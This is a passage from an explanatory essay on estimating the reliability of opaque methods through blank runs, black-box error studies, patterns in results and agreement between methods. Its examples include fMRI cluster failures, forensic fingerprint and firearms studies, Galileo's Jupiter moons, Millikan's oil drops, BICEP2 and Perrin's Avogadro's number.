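Better instruments showed that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112°C before it boiled. Henry Cavendish recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead, because the steam's temperature was much steadier. About a century later, John Aitken found that without dust, steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing. Thermometer makers had relied on the steam point all that time without knowing that dust in the air kept it steady.

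Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. When mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all set to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, alcohol reads 44 and water 26 at the temperature where mercury reads 50. De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated value was 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton disputed. De Luc could treat the calculated temperatures as known only if that assumption was correct.

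In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test that did not need this assumption. He reasoned that a type of thermometer can't be accurate if two thermometers of that type give different readings at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduces figures from Chang in which two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5 and 354 when an air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

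Regnault's test could rule out an inconsistent type of thermometer, but it could not prove that a consistent type was right. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320°C. If thermometers filled with the same gas had always agreed perfectly with each other, the test could not have shown which of the two gases, if either, gave the true temperature.

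Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. This was reasonable because the tubes held little air. If they held 2% of the air, for example, and the mercury thermometer caused a 1% error in correcting for it, the error in the total would be only 0.02%. An imperfect standard can therefore help build a better one if its errors have little effect on the new instrument.

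Chang calls this process of successive correction epistemic iteration. It needs a starting point that is at least roughly right, and a way to find its errors using later results. Thermometer makers could start from their sense of touch, and they could heat and cool things as often as they liked. Weber and his critics had no such starting point, because nobody could feel a gravitational wave, produce a detectable one, or name an occasion when one had certainly passed through a bar.

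## Measuring error rates without opening the method

To count an opaque method's mistakes fairly, people have to hide the right answers from everyone who could influence the result, as Chadwick did when he tested the counters in Vienna.

In a blank run, researchers put something known to lack the feature through the whole method, including any choices made while analysing the data. Weber's clock mix-up was in effect an accidental blank run, and his method failed it. Like a surrogate signal, a blank has to resemble the real cases in whatever affects the method's result. For a tool that interprets neural networks, the blank may be a network whose weights are set at random.

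### How many blanks it takes

A method that gives no false positives in n blank runs may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of no false positives in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%. Unless n is very small, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

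A method that gives no false positives on 60 blank samples could still have a false positive rate of about 5%. Even if it never misses a real case, its likelihood ratio for a positive result might be only 20 (100% divided by 5%).

| Clean blanks | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Largest likelihood ratio they support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
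| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of a claim from 1% to 17%, so sixty clean blanks are far too few for a single result to establish a surprising claim.

The upper limit is a cautious figure rather than a best guess. Someone who first assumed that every false positive rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely would expect a rate of 1 in 62 after 60 clean blanks, which gives a ratio of up to 62. That ratio depends partly on the starting assumption, and someone who suspected a hidden fault would get a lower ratio.

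When some blanks fail, the upper limit is higher. For example, two of the autoencoder's 50 control transcripts were flagged, which puts the upper limit at about 12%. Those controls support a ratio of at most about 8, and only if the model did not suspect a test in any of them.

Users need to test cases known to have the feature as well as blanks, because a device that always gives a negative result passes every blank. By the same arithmetic, a method that finds all 60 of these cases probably has a sensitivity of at least 95%. The blanks also have to be separate samples, not repeated readings of one.

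### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps brain activity indirectly, by measuring changes in blood oxygen. Software divides the scan into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for a response to what the person in the scanner is doing.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking active by luck, about 130 will. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reported that no active regions remained when the researchers reanalysed the scan with a correction for the number of tests.

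The scan of one fish showed that an analysis without the correction could find activity in a brain that had none, but one scan can't establish how often this happens. Uncorrected analyses may have been common. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, of which 41% did not report a formal correction.

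### Resting brains as blanks

The corrections also needed testing. The simplest one requires a much stronger response from every voxel. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that this correction misses real activity because it treats neighbouring voxels as independent when they are not. Many researchers therefore look for clusters. They mark every voxel above some threshold, then check whether any group of touching voxels is larger than noise would be likely to produce.

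In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the three most common software packages on brain scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if the people had been performing tasks at certain times, or split the people at random into two groups and looked for differences. They ran about 3 million group analyses. With the packages set to a 5% error rate, no more than 5% of the analyses should have found a false cluster anywhere in the brain, but up to 70% did for some combinations of package and settings.

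At a false positive rate of 5%, finding a cluster has a likelihood ratio of at most 20 for the claim that the brain responded somewhere, but at 70% the ratio is at most about 1.4. A cluster in a region the researchers named in advance is better evidence, because noise is far less likely to produce one there.

The main cause was a false assumption about noise. The software's formula assumed that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so noise alone produces large clusters more often than the formula predicts. Researchers had mostly checked these methods on simulated scans whose noise followed the formula, so those checks couldn't reveal the error. Eklund and his colleagues found it by counting false positives. They also found that a different procedure, which shuffles the data many times and records how large the clusters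 get, generally kept the false positive rate close to 5%.

The severity of the problem depended on the settings. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the same results show cluster tests failing only when the first threshold is low, a well-known weakness of the formula. Tests based on peak height controlled false positives acceptably. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) add that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which analysts resample their scans, which the 2016 study left at the default of 2 mm.

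Other critics questioned whether resting scans are true blanks, because a resting brain is still active and its rhythms could in principle line up with an imaginary task. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded by trying other imaginary tasks and examining the noise that the body adds to a scan. The test that randomly splits healthy people into two groups is less open to this objection, because the groups should differ only by chance.

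The 2016 paper originally stated that its results called about 40,000 fMRI studies into question. The authors later changed this to "a number of" studies, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the most error-prone kind of cluster test. Not all of those studies are wrong, since a strong response would also pass a stricter test.

### Examiners as black boxes

Comparing two fingerprints by eye is another opaque method. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed such methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It concluded that examiners' long experience and professional training can't establish how reliable the methods are. In an addendum, PCAST wrote that the only way to find out is to test how often examiners get the right answer on samples of known origin. Researchers call this kind of test a black-box study because it doesn't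 examine how the examiners reach their conclusions.

Of the seven methods that PCAST reviewed, two had clear empirical support and three had no proper tests. Firearms comparison had a single well-designed study, and DNA mixture analysis had been tested only on mixtures of limited complexity. The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria and never said how many studies would be enough. The second complaint is fair, but no single number would be right for every method. The number of test cases needed depends on how strong a claim examiners want to make in court and how many kinds of case they want it to cover.

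The main evidence for fingerprints was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. One print in each pair was the kind people leave by accident on objects, and the other came from a known finger. To make the task hard, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints to use in the pairs from different fingers.

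The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.15%. The 95% upper limit is about 0.3%, so these data support a likelihood ratio of at most about 350 for an identification. The examiners missed matches far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of pairs from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made at least one such mistake.

No two examiners made the same false identification, which suggests that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would have caught all six. The six errors involved five prints. Four of these came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with glue vapour and pale powder, although only 18% of the prints in the different-finger pairs came from such surfaces. The treatment often left the ridges light instead of dark. Counting the errors thus revealed a likely cause that nobody had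 to understand beforehand.

Another test, with 109 examiners, found a false positive rate of 3.0%, about 20 times as high. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, PCAST recommended telling jurors that the rate could be as high as 1 in 18.

A newer study by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, used 156 examiners and a larger database. The examiners identified 62.6% of the matching pairs as matches and 0.2% of the non-matching pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 300. One participant made most of the false identifications. If that person judged all 80 different-finger pairs assigned to each participant, their error rate was above 10%, and the rate for everyone else was about 0.1% or less. The average may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate of the particular examiner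 testifying in court.

### What to do with "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder and bullet. In many early studies, every cartridge case had a match in the set, so examiners could choose the closest one, but in a real investigation there may be no match.

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) avoided this flaw in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. They had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons of cases fired from two models of pistol that had been in general circulation. The examiners made five false identifications and one false elimination (wrongly saying that two cases came from different guns). They also answered "inconclusive" 382 times, and the error rate depends on how one counts those answers. The table shows the ways to count them for the 900 comparisons of cases from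 different guns.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 5 of 577 | 0.9% |
| Keep it in the total but not as an error | 5 of 900 | 0.6% |
| Count it as an error | 328 of 900 | 36% |

Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, note that studies almost always treat "inconclusive" as correct. The argument for this is that an examiner who can't tell should say so, but it would give a perfect record to an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time. Excluding inconclusive answers has a similar problem. Guyll and colleagues imagine a technique that identifies one matching pair in 100 and is inconclusive on the other 99. With those 99 excluded, its sensitivity would be 100%.

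Some researchers want a panel of experts to decide whether each comparison contained enough information for a firm answer. Critics reply that a panel could then mark an identification as wrong even if the two cartridge cases came from the same gun. The panel could also be mistaken.

Guyll and colleagues count "inconclusive" as neither right nor wrong and calculate a likelihood ratio for each possible answer. This settles most of the dispute for anyone who wants to know how strong each answer is as evidence. An identification had a ratio of about 177 in favour of the same gun (the 95% interval starts at 71). "Inconclusive" favoured different guns, because examiners gave it for 36% of the pairs from different guns and only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. It multiplied the odds of different guns by 5.6 overall, by 3.2 for one model of pistol and by 56 for the other. A jury that treats "inconclusive"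 as no information may therefore be ignoring evidence for the defence.

### Software that reports a likelihood ratio

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Analysts use probabilistic genotyping software to judge whether a suspect is one of them. The software reports a likelihood ratio, which can be in the millions, for the claim that the suspect contributed DNA.

Testing people known not to have contributed to a DNA mixture can partly check the likelihood ratios that software reports. If the ratios are right, at most one in a million non-contributors should receive a ratio of a million or more, because each such result is at least a million times less probable for a non-contributor than for a contributor, and the probabilities for a contributor can't add up to more than 1. However, if a laboratory tests 3,000 known non-contributors and none receives such a ratio,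 it has shown only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The claim that the rate is another 1,000 times lower depends on the software's model of the DNA. A computer can compare millions of invented profiles with one mixture, but people have to prepare the mixtures of known composition, so there will be far fewer of those.

In 2016 PCAST accepted probabilistic genotyping software only for DNA mixtures with up to three contributors, where the person of interest supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. In December 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published its final review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, by Butler, Iyer and colleagues. The review describes probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures, but says that laboratories need validation data from known samples as complex as those in their casework. Mixtures are harder to interpret when they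 have more contributors, less DNA from each, or contributors who share many genetic variants.

Butler and colleagues originally set out to use public data to assess how reliable the software is. They concluded that this was not feasible for casework as a whole, largely because a sample has no single true likelihood ratio. Analysts can make different reasonable assumptions and get different ratios. Studies over two decades have also found that laboratories given the same mixture can produce a wide range of results.

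The public validation data were too sparse for outsiders to judge the software's reliability. Several laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their studies privately, but the team declined, because readers would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Proficiency tests did not supply the missing data, since most used DNA from one person or simple mixtures of two people with plenty of DNA. At the start of 2025, laboratories had a promising method and many private tests of it, but outsiders could not check how well it worked on the hardest mixtures.

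### Cases that the tests leave out

A measured error rate applies only to the kinds of case tested. Suppose a method gives no false positives on 1,000 blanks, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at 0.3%. Suppose also that 5% of real cases are of a kind missing from the blanks, and that the method gives false positives on 40% of that kind. Its false positive rate in use is then at least 2%, and a positive result for a case of that kind has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5. Including 50 blanks of that kind would have made the problem obvious, because about 20 would have given false positives.

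The people in a test may also differ from those outside it. Khan and Carriquiry object that black-box studies rely on unrepresentative examiners, often volunteers, and that many answers are missing. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that the newer fingerprint study received 14,224 of the 15,600 responses its design called for. About 1,100 of the missing responses were for pairs of prints from different fingers. Examiners may have put off the hardest pairs. If they had completed these comparisons and made false identifications in 2% of them, the total number of false identifications would have roughly doubled. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) find methodological problems in every black-box study of firearms comparison.

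A method can also pass its tests on one question while people use it to answer another. Tests on mixtures of known DNA can show how well DNA software identifies whose DNA is on a light switch, but not whether that person touched the switch during the crime, touched it a week earlier, or shook hands with somebody who did.

Finally, people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The 173 examiners in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (2021) had volunteered and knew they were in a study, although it was double-blind in the sense that they had no contact with the research team that could give away the answers. An examiner who wants to avoid a recorded mistake may answer "inconclusive" in a test but make an identification from the same marks in casework. If the examiners in Guyll and colleagues' study had turned even one in 20 of their inconclusive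 answers on different guns into identifications, false identifications would have risen from 5 to about 21 and the false positive rate from 0.6% to 2.3%. The likelihood ratio for an identification would have fallen to about 40.

The remedy is to slip test items into ordinary casework. Ulery and colleagues thought this would be ideal but often impractical, especially where examiners handle physical evidence and laboratories must document everyone who has had it. Some laboratories run such programmes, and *Blind testing in firearms* describes one. There is a dispute over how to compare such results with those of the national studies. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, told Undark (2026) that setting nationwide testing beside tests in one laboratory "is comparing apples to oranges". The journal that published a 2025 paper making such a comparison is investigating concerns about the paper.

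## Judging reliability from the pattern of the results

Sometimes there are no known cases to test a method on. Galileo, for example, could not test his telescope on a planet already known to have moons. In such cases, people sometimes judge the method by the pattern of its results. If no plausible fault would produce that pattern, the method is probably working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the strategies physicists use, with Galileo's observations of Jupiter and Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge as examples.

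The strength of the argument depends on the pattern's likelihood ratio:

P(pattern if the effect is real) / P(pattern if it is an artifact)

An orderly result is not evidence of a real effect if an artifact would be just as likely to produce it. To measure the strength of the evidence, divide the probability of the pattern if the effect is real by its probability if the effect is not real. The second probability has to cover every artifact that might be at work. Suppose a real effect would produce the pattern 90% of the time, and the faults people have thought of would produce it one time in 1,000. For those faults alone, the ratio is 900. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that, if the effect is not real, the cause is a fault nobody has considered, which would produce the pattern half the time. The second probability is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.026, and the ratio drops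 to about 35. "No plausible fault would do this" is a claim about how the method goes wrong, so the argument needs at least a partial error model.

### Spots near Jupiter

On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three bright points in a line with Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. The next night all three were to the west. If they were background stars, Jupiter had moved east, but at that time of year it should have been moving west. On the 10th he saw only two points, both to the east. He kept drawing what he saw until early March, and by then he had concluded that four moons were circling the planet.

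Longhin (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of Galilei's observations of Jupiter satellites*, compared 64 of these drawings with a modern simulation of the sky. They match almost perfectly, apart from one on 12 February that puts the moon Io on the wrong side. Galileo recorded almost no moons within one planet's width of Jupiter's edge, which makes sense because the planet's glare would have hidden them there.

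The points also fit Kepler's third law, which Kepler worked out from the orbits of the planets and published in 1619. For bodies circling the same object, the cube of the orbit's radius divided by the square of the period should be constant. The table uses the periods and radii that Longhin fitted to Galileo's written measurements.

| Moon | Period T (days) | Radius R (arcminutes) | R³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
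| Io | 1.77 | 3.13 | 9.7 |
| Europa | 3.54 | 5.24 | 11.5 |
| Ganymede | 7.14 | 7.86 | 9.5 |
| Callisto | 16.61 | 12.95 | 7.9 |

From Io to Callisto, the square of the period grows 88-fold, while the last column stays between 7.9 and 11.5. The agreement is rough, partly because cubing a radius triples any small percentage error in it. Longhin used the simulation to match each point to a moon, so Galileo could not have made this argument in 1610. But a frequency analysis that did not match points to moons found the periods of Ganymede and Callisto.

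All of Galileo's angles were about 1.4 times too large. Longhin suspects that Galileo took Jupiter's disc to be one arcminute wide, when it was about two thirds of that. Because the error was nearly the same for all four moons, it hardly affected the fit to Kepler's law. The pattern is therefore very good evidence that the moons exist, but it doesn't support Galileo's figures for their distances from Jupiter.

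In his 1975 book *Against Method*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that Galileo had little reason to trust the telescope for observing the sky, because he knew hardly any optical theory. The telescope worked well on Earth, where people could walk over and check, but in the sky it also showed things that were not there. Some of Galileo's contemporaries had similar doubts. Norman Gray's lecture slides on the telescope describe a demonstration in Bologna in April 1610 at which some of the twenty guests could not see anything. Martin Horky, who was there, wrote to Kepler that the telescope made some stars look double.

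Zik and Hon (2013), in *Galileo's knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope*, reply that Galileo knew more optics than historians usually think. They calculate that his telescope of August 1609 needed an eyepiece of 13.7 dioptres, while spectacle lenses of the time reached only about 5. They take this as a sign that he understood how two lenses magnify together. But he never published a theory of the telescope, and a patient craftsman might have found the same lenses by trial and error.

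A better reply is that Galileo needed only a rough idea of what bad lenses do, not a theory of the telescope. Bad lenses blur, add coloured fringes and produce ghost images. A ghost image should turn when the observer turns the lens, and should appear beside other bright objects too. It is very hard to think of a flaw in the glass that would put four points beside Jupiter alone and move each one back and forth with its own period. Feyerabend's objection is stronger against the observations from the first few nights, when there was less of a pattern to explain. Others could soon check the observations for themselves. According to *European Longitude Prizes. I. Longitude Determination in the Spanish Empire* (2020), Kepler, Thomas Harriot and Jesuit mathematicians in Rome were all following the moons by the end of the year.

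### Charges in whole steps

Millikan watched tiny oil drops between two metal plates and timed how fast each moved when he switched on an electric field. Now and then a drop caught a charged particle from the air, and its speed changed. For a single drop, the change in speed is proportional to the change in charge, so if the speed changes by 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and then 0.9 mm per second, the charge appears to come in units. In 1911 Millikan wrote that he had seen between one and two thousand changes, and that every one was either the same fixed amount of charge or a small multiple of it.

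Suppose charge could take any value, and Millikan counted a change as a whole number of units if it was within 5% of a unit on either side. About 10% of changes would pass by luck, and the chance of 20 passing in a row would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

That calculation assumes an artifact would scatter the readings evenly, but some would not. A stopwatch that shows only fifths of a second also produces readings in steps. But the size of those steps, converted into charge, would depend on the drop's speed, and Millikan found the same unit for fast and slow drops.

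Millikan's value for the unit of charge was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. As with Galileo's angles, the mistake changed every measurement in the same proportion, so the measured charges were still whole multiples of a single unit.

### Neutrinos without muons

The physicists who searched for weak neutral currents with CERN's bubble chamber, Gargamelle, had to show that stray neutrons were not producing their candidate events. One argument relied on where the events happened. Neutrons travel only about 80 cm through the liquid before they hit something, while neutrinos pass through almost anything. Neutron events should therefore cluster where neutrons enter, while neutrino events should be spread evenly, as the candidates were. Short histories such as *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) present this even spread as the expected result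 of neutral currents.

If all the neutrons entered at the front, about 92% of the events they caused would fall in the first half of the four-metre region the physicists examined. One candidate in each half would then multiply the odds in favour of neutrinos by 3.6. If the 102 candidates from the neutrino beam were split equally between the halves, together they would multiply the odds by more than 10²⁸.

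The argument nearly failed at a meeting in March 1973, when Haidt and Jack Fry pointed out an alternative that the others had left out, as Haidt (2004) recalls in *The discovery of the weak neutral currents*. The neutrino beam was wide, so it also struck the heavy magnet coils around the chamber. Neutrons from the coils would enter the chamber from the sides along its whole length, so their events would be spread evenly too. The likelihood ratio against this alternative is about 1, however many candidate events there are. Fast neutrons could also set off cascades of further particles, which would carry the background deeper into the chamber. In slides from 2023, Haidt describes the position after the meeting as "No distinctive feature left".

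The group therefore had to calculate the background. *The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents* (Haidt, 2015) explains that the physicists used 15 events in which the neutrino collision that released the neutron was visible inside the chamber. If all 102 candidates were also due to neutrons, there must have been 6.8 neutrons from hidden collisions for every one from a visible collision. The group calculated that this ratio could be only 1 ± 0.3. On more realistic assumptions it was 0.7, which meant that neutrons explained about 10 of the candidates.

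Some physicists were more impressed by a single photograph of an isolated electron, apparently struck by a neutrino that bounced off. The main known background should have produced only about 0.03 such pictures. That supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 34, which is substantial but not enough on its own to establish a new kind of interaction.

Critics kept attacking the calculation, especially its treatment of cascades. At the end of 1973 CERN fired protons of known energy into the chamber, because protons start cascades in the same way as neutrons. The group set out the questions beforehand and used its program to predict the answers. The cascades were as long as predicted. Haidt writes that this disposed of all the criticisms. He is defending his own work, but the program did pass a test it could have failed.

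### Swirls that dust could make

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Theorists had predicted years before that gravitational waves from inflation would leave such swirls. Inflation is a burst of very rapid expansion that many cosmologists believe happened in the universe's first fraction of a second. The signal had roughly the right form and size, and it was about seven standard deviations from what the team expected without the waves.

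The team had also divided its data in many ways to look for faults in the telescope. It found none, and the signal did come from the sky. However, dust grains in our galaxy line up with its magnetic field and give off polarised radiation that can form the same swirling pattern. The team had considered dust, but it was too faint to matter in the available models, and there was no good published map of polarised dust in that part of the sky.

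Dust is relatively brighter at higher frequencies, so measurements at several frequencies can separate it from the background radiation, but BICEP2 observed at only one. In September 2014 the Planck team, whose satellite had measured the dust at a higher frequency, reported that the dust could be bright enough to account for the whole signal. A joint analysis by the two teams in 2015 found no significant evidence of gravitational waves from inflation.

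The seven-standard-deviation figure compared the signal with random noise and the sources already in the team's model, not with brighter dust. Suppose a cosmologist had given a 30% chance that dust was bright enough to produce the signal. The probability of seeing the signal without gravitational waves would then be at least 30%, so the likelihood ratio in favor of gravitational waves would be at most 3.3. More data at the same frequency would have made the swirls clearer but would not have raised that maximum.

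### Changing the object

René Blondlot's N-rays also gave orderly results. In 1903 he reported that the rays slightly brightened a faint spark and, later, a dimly glowing screen. He passed them through an aluminium prism and moved the screen to find where it brightened. He calculated the rays' wavelengths from these positions, and he could find the same positions again.

The American physicist R. W. Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy in 1904. During a demonstration in the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism. Nothing was left to spread the rays out, but the observers still found the bright places where they had before. Blondlot had not considered his own expectation as a possible cause. A glow at the limit of what the eye can see seems to brighten and fade by itself, and someone who knows where it ought to brighten will tend to see it brighten there. An expectant observer was therefore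 about as likely to produce orderly readings as real rays were.

Wood's trick is an example of intervention, which means changing something in a known way to see whether the reading changes with it. Intervention is usually the strongest test of this kind because the experimenter chooses the pattern. An artifact can match that pattern only by responding to the same change, and the observer's expectations cannot respond to a change the observer does not know about. Suppose an assistant switches a source on or off at random 20 times, out of the observer's sight. An observer who is only guessing has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right, and a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. The *Revue scientifique* proposed a similar test to Blondlot, in which only some of a set of sealed boxes would contain a supposed source of N-rays. He declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate.

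An intervention is more informative if you can predict how far it should move the reading. Suppose a chemist's instrument reads 50 micrograms of lead per litre in a water sample. The chemist adds another 10 micrograms per litre, and the reading rises only to 58. Something in the water is probably reducing the response to 80% of what it should be, and the original concentration was nearer 62.5. But if dirty glassware adds 5 to every reading, that doesn't affect the rise, so this test can't detect it.

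When an intervention changes a result, it rules out only the artifacts that would have stayed the same. If a biologist moves a microscope slide and a dark spot moves with it, the spot isn't on the lens, but it may still be dirt on the slide. The intervention can also create an artifact. A stain that makes part of a cell visible may react with the cell and leave deposits. This is why experimenters also make changes that should have no effect, such as adding the stain's liquid without the dye.

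Galileo could not interfere with Jupiter's moons, and nobody can remove the dust from the galaxy. Astronomers can only change the instrument or wait for the object to change in a way they have predicted. By 1613 Galileo was publishing the moons' expected positions for the coming weeks.

### Patterns chosen afterwards

All these arguments assume that people would not have been equally impressed by some other pattern. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles by plotting the number of events against mass and searching for bumps. They usually accepted a bump of three standard deviations, because noise produces one that large in only 0.27% of places. But they drew so many graphs that noise alone was likely to produce one somewhere, as it did in the dead salmon's brain. The chance is 93% for 1,000 independent places, so finding a bump somewhere has a likelihood ratio of at most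 1.07. Physicists later raised the standard to four standard deviations, which lowers the chance for 1,000 places to about 6%.

People can also create a pattern by choosing which data to keep. In 1913 Millikan published results for 58 drops and said they were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left out dozens. If he had dropped the ones whose charges didn't fit, his selection would have been partly responsible for the pattern of whole multiples. Franklin recalculated the value of the charge with many of the missing drops included and found that it barely changed, but readers in 1913 had no way of knowing that.

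Predicting a pattern before seeing the results prevents anyone from choosing one to fit them. Kepler's law is a fair test of whether the points of light Galileo saw near Jupiter were moons, because Kepler found the law by studying the planets and so could not have chosen it to suit the moons.

People who can't predict a result can still commit to a method of analysis before they see the result. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle about 340 degrees, and did not measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the work. Until then he could not tell whether a correction was moving his answer towards the accepted value. Physicists now call this blind analysis. They often do it by having a computer add a secret number to the result, and they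 remove that number only after deciding which data to keep and which corrections to make.

Blind analysis and advance prediction keep researchers from choosing a pattern to match the data or adjusting the analysis to produce the pattern they expect, but they don't make a shared artifact less likely. The OPERA team's analysis was blind, and a loose cable still made its neutrinos look too fast. Theorists had predicted the swirls long before BICEP2 saw them, but dust could produce them too. Researchers still have to find and measure the other possible causes of a pattern.

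Analysts sometimes discover a real mistake after seeing the answer and have to correct it, but they may be less inclined to look for mistakes when they like the result. New data can help with this bias, and with bumps found by searching. If physicists use new data to check just one of the 1,000 places and find another departure of three standard deviations, noise had only a 0.27% chance of producing it there, so the likelihood ratio can be as high as 370.

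## Judging reliability from agreement between methods

A second method with different weaknesses can expose a fault that repeating the first would miss. For example, Planck's measurements at a higher frequency could show how much of BICEP2's signal came from dust, which more BICEP2 data at the same frequency could not have done. When the second method gives the same answer as the first, people often conclude that both work. Philosophers call this kind of argument robustness or triangulation. Nederbragt (2003) prefers "multiple derivability" and requires the methods to be independent and to draw on different background knowledge.

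We can judge reliability from agreement between two methods without a model of either, as in Hacking's example of dense bodies in blood platelets. We only need some reason to think that no error affects both methods in the same way.

### Why agreement would be a coincidence

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with a simple version of the argument. If each of n methods has a probability p of being misleading, and the methods fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is pⁿ. For three methods that each have a false positive rate of 10%, that is 0.1%. If the methods also never miss a real case, three positive results have a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

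Even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a claim's probability from 1 in 10,000 to only 9%. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) mentions, without endorsing, the complaint that arguments from coincidence neglect this starting probability.

Shared errors are usually a bigger problem. Suppose a common fault has a 2% chance of making all three methods give a false positive. The chance of three false positives is then about 2.1% instead of 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to 48. Adding more methods with the same weakness could not raise the ratio above 50.

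Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could have disagreed in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven kinds of microscope that show Hacking's dense bodies in the same pattern, including fluorescence, electron and acoustic microscopes. Suppose an image is divided into 100 squares and five of them contain a spot. There are about 75 million ways to choose five squares, so two microscopes that produced spots independently at random would be very unlikely to show the same pattern.

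However, the matching patterns show only that something in the specimen produces the spots, and it could be dirt. Other evidence supports the conclusion that the spots are a natural part of the platelet. Dense bodies also appear in unfixed, unstained whole platelets, and people with certain platelet disorders have few or none.

Scientists also rely on theory when they decide that two microscopes are different. An acoustic microscope uses sound and an electron microscope uses a beam of electrons, so scientists can reasonably expect them to go wrong in different ways. Two opaque methods may look just as different but still share the part that causes the errors. For example, two laboratory analysers from different makers may contain the same sensor.

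### Thirteen routes to Avogadro's number

The best-known case of agreement is the French physicist Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* recounts that Perrin counted thirteen independent ways of measuring it. His values ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

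One way to find Avogadro's number uses electrolysis, in which an electric current splits a compound. Splitting one mole of hydrochloric acid always takes about 96,500 coulombs. If each hydrogen ion carries one unit of charge, dividing the total charge by that unit gives Avogadro's number. With a unit of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the answer is 6.0 × 10²³.

Perrin also counted tiny grains suspended in a liquid. They become rarer with height, just as air does, and how quickly they thin out depends on Avogadro's number:

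N = RT ln 2 / (wh)

Here w is the weight of a grain minus the liquid's buoyancy, and h is the height over which the number of grains halves. RT is the gas constant times the absolute temperature, or about 2,440 joules at room temperature. If w is 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons and h is 0.03 mm, N is about 7 × 10²³.

An electric current in acid and a cloud of grains in a liquid have very little in common. If all thirteen methods were unsound and each could have given any value within a 1,000-fold range, with every power of ten equally likely, the chance of getting thirteen values as close together as Perrin's would be less than one in 10¹⁶. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that the values agree because they have a common cause, the existence of atoms.

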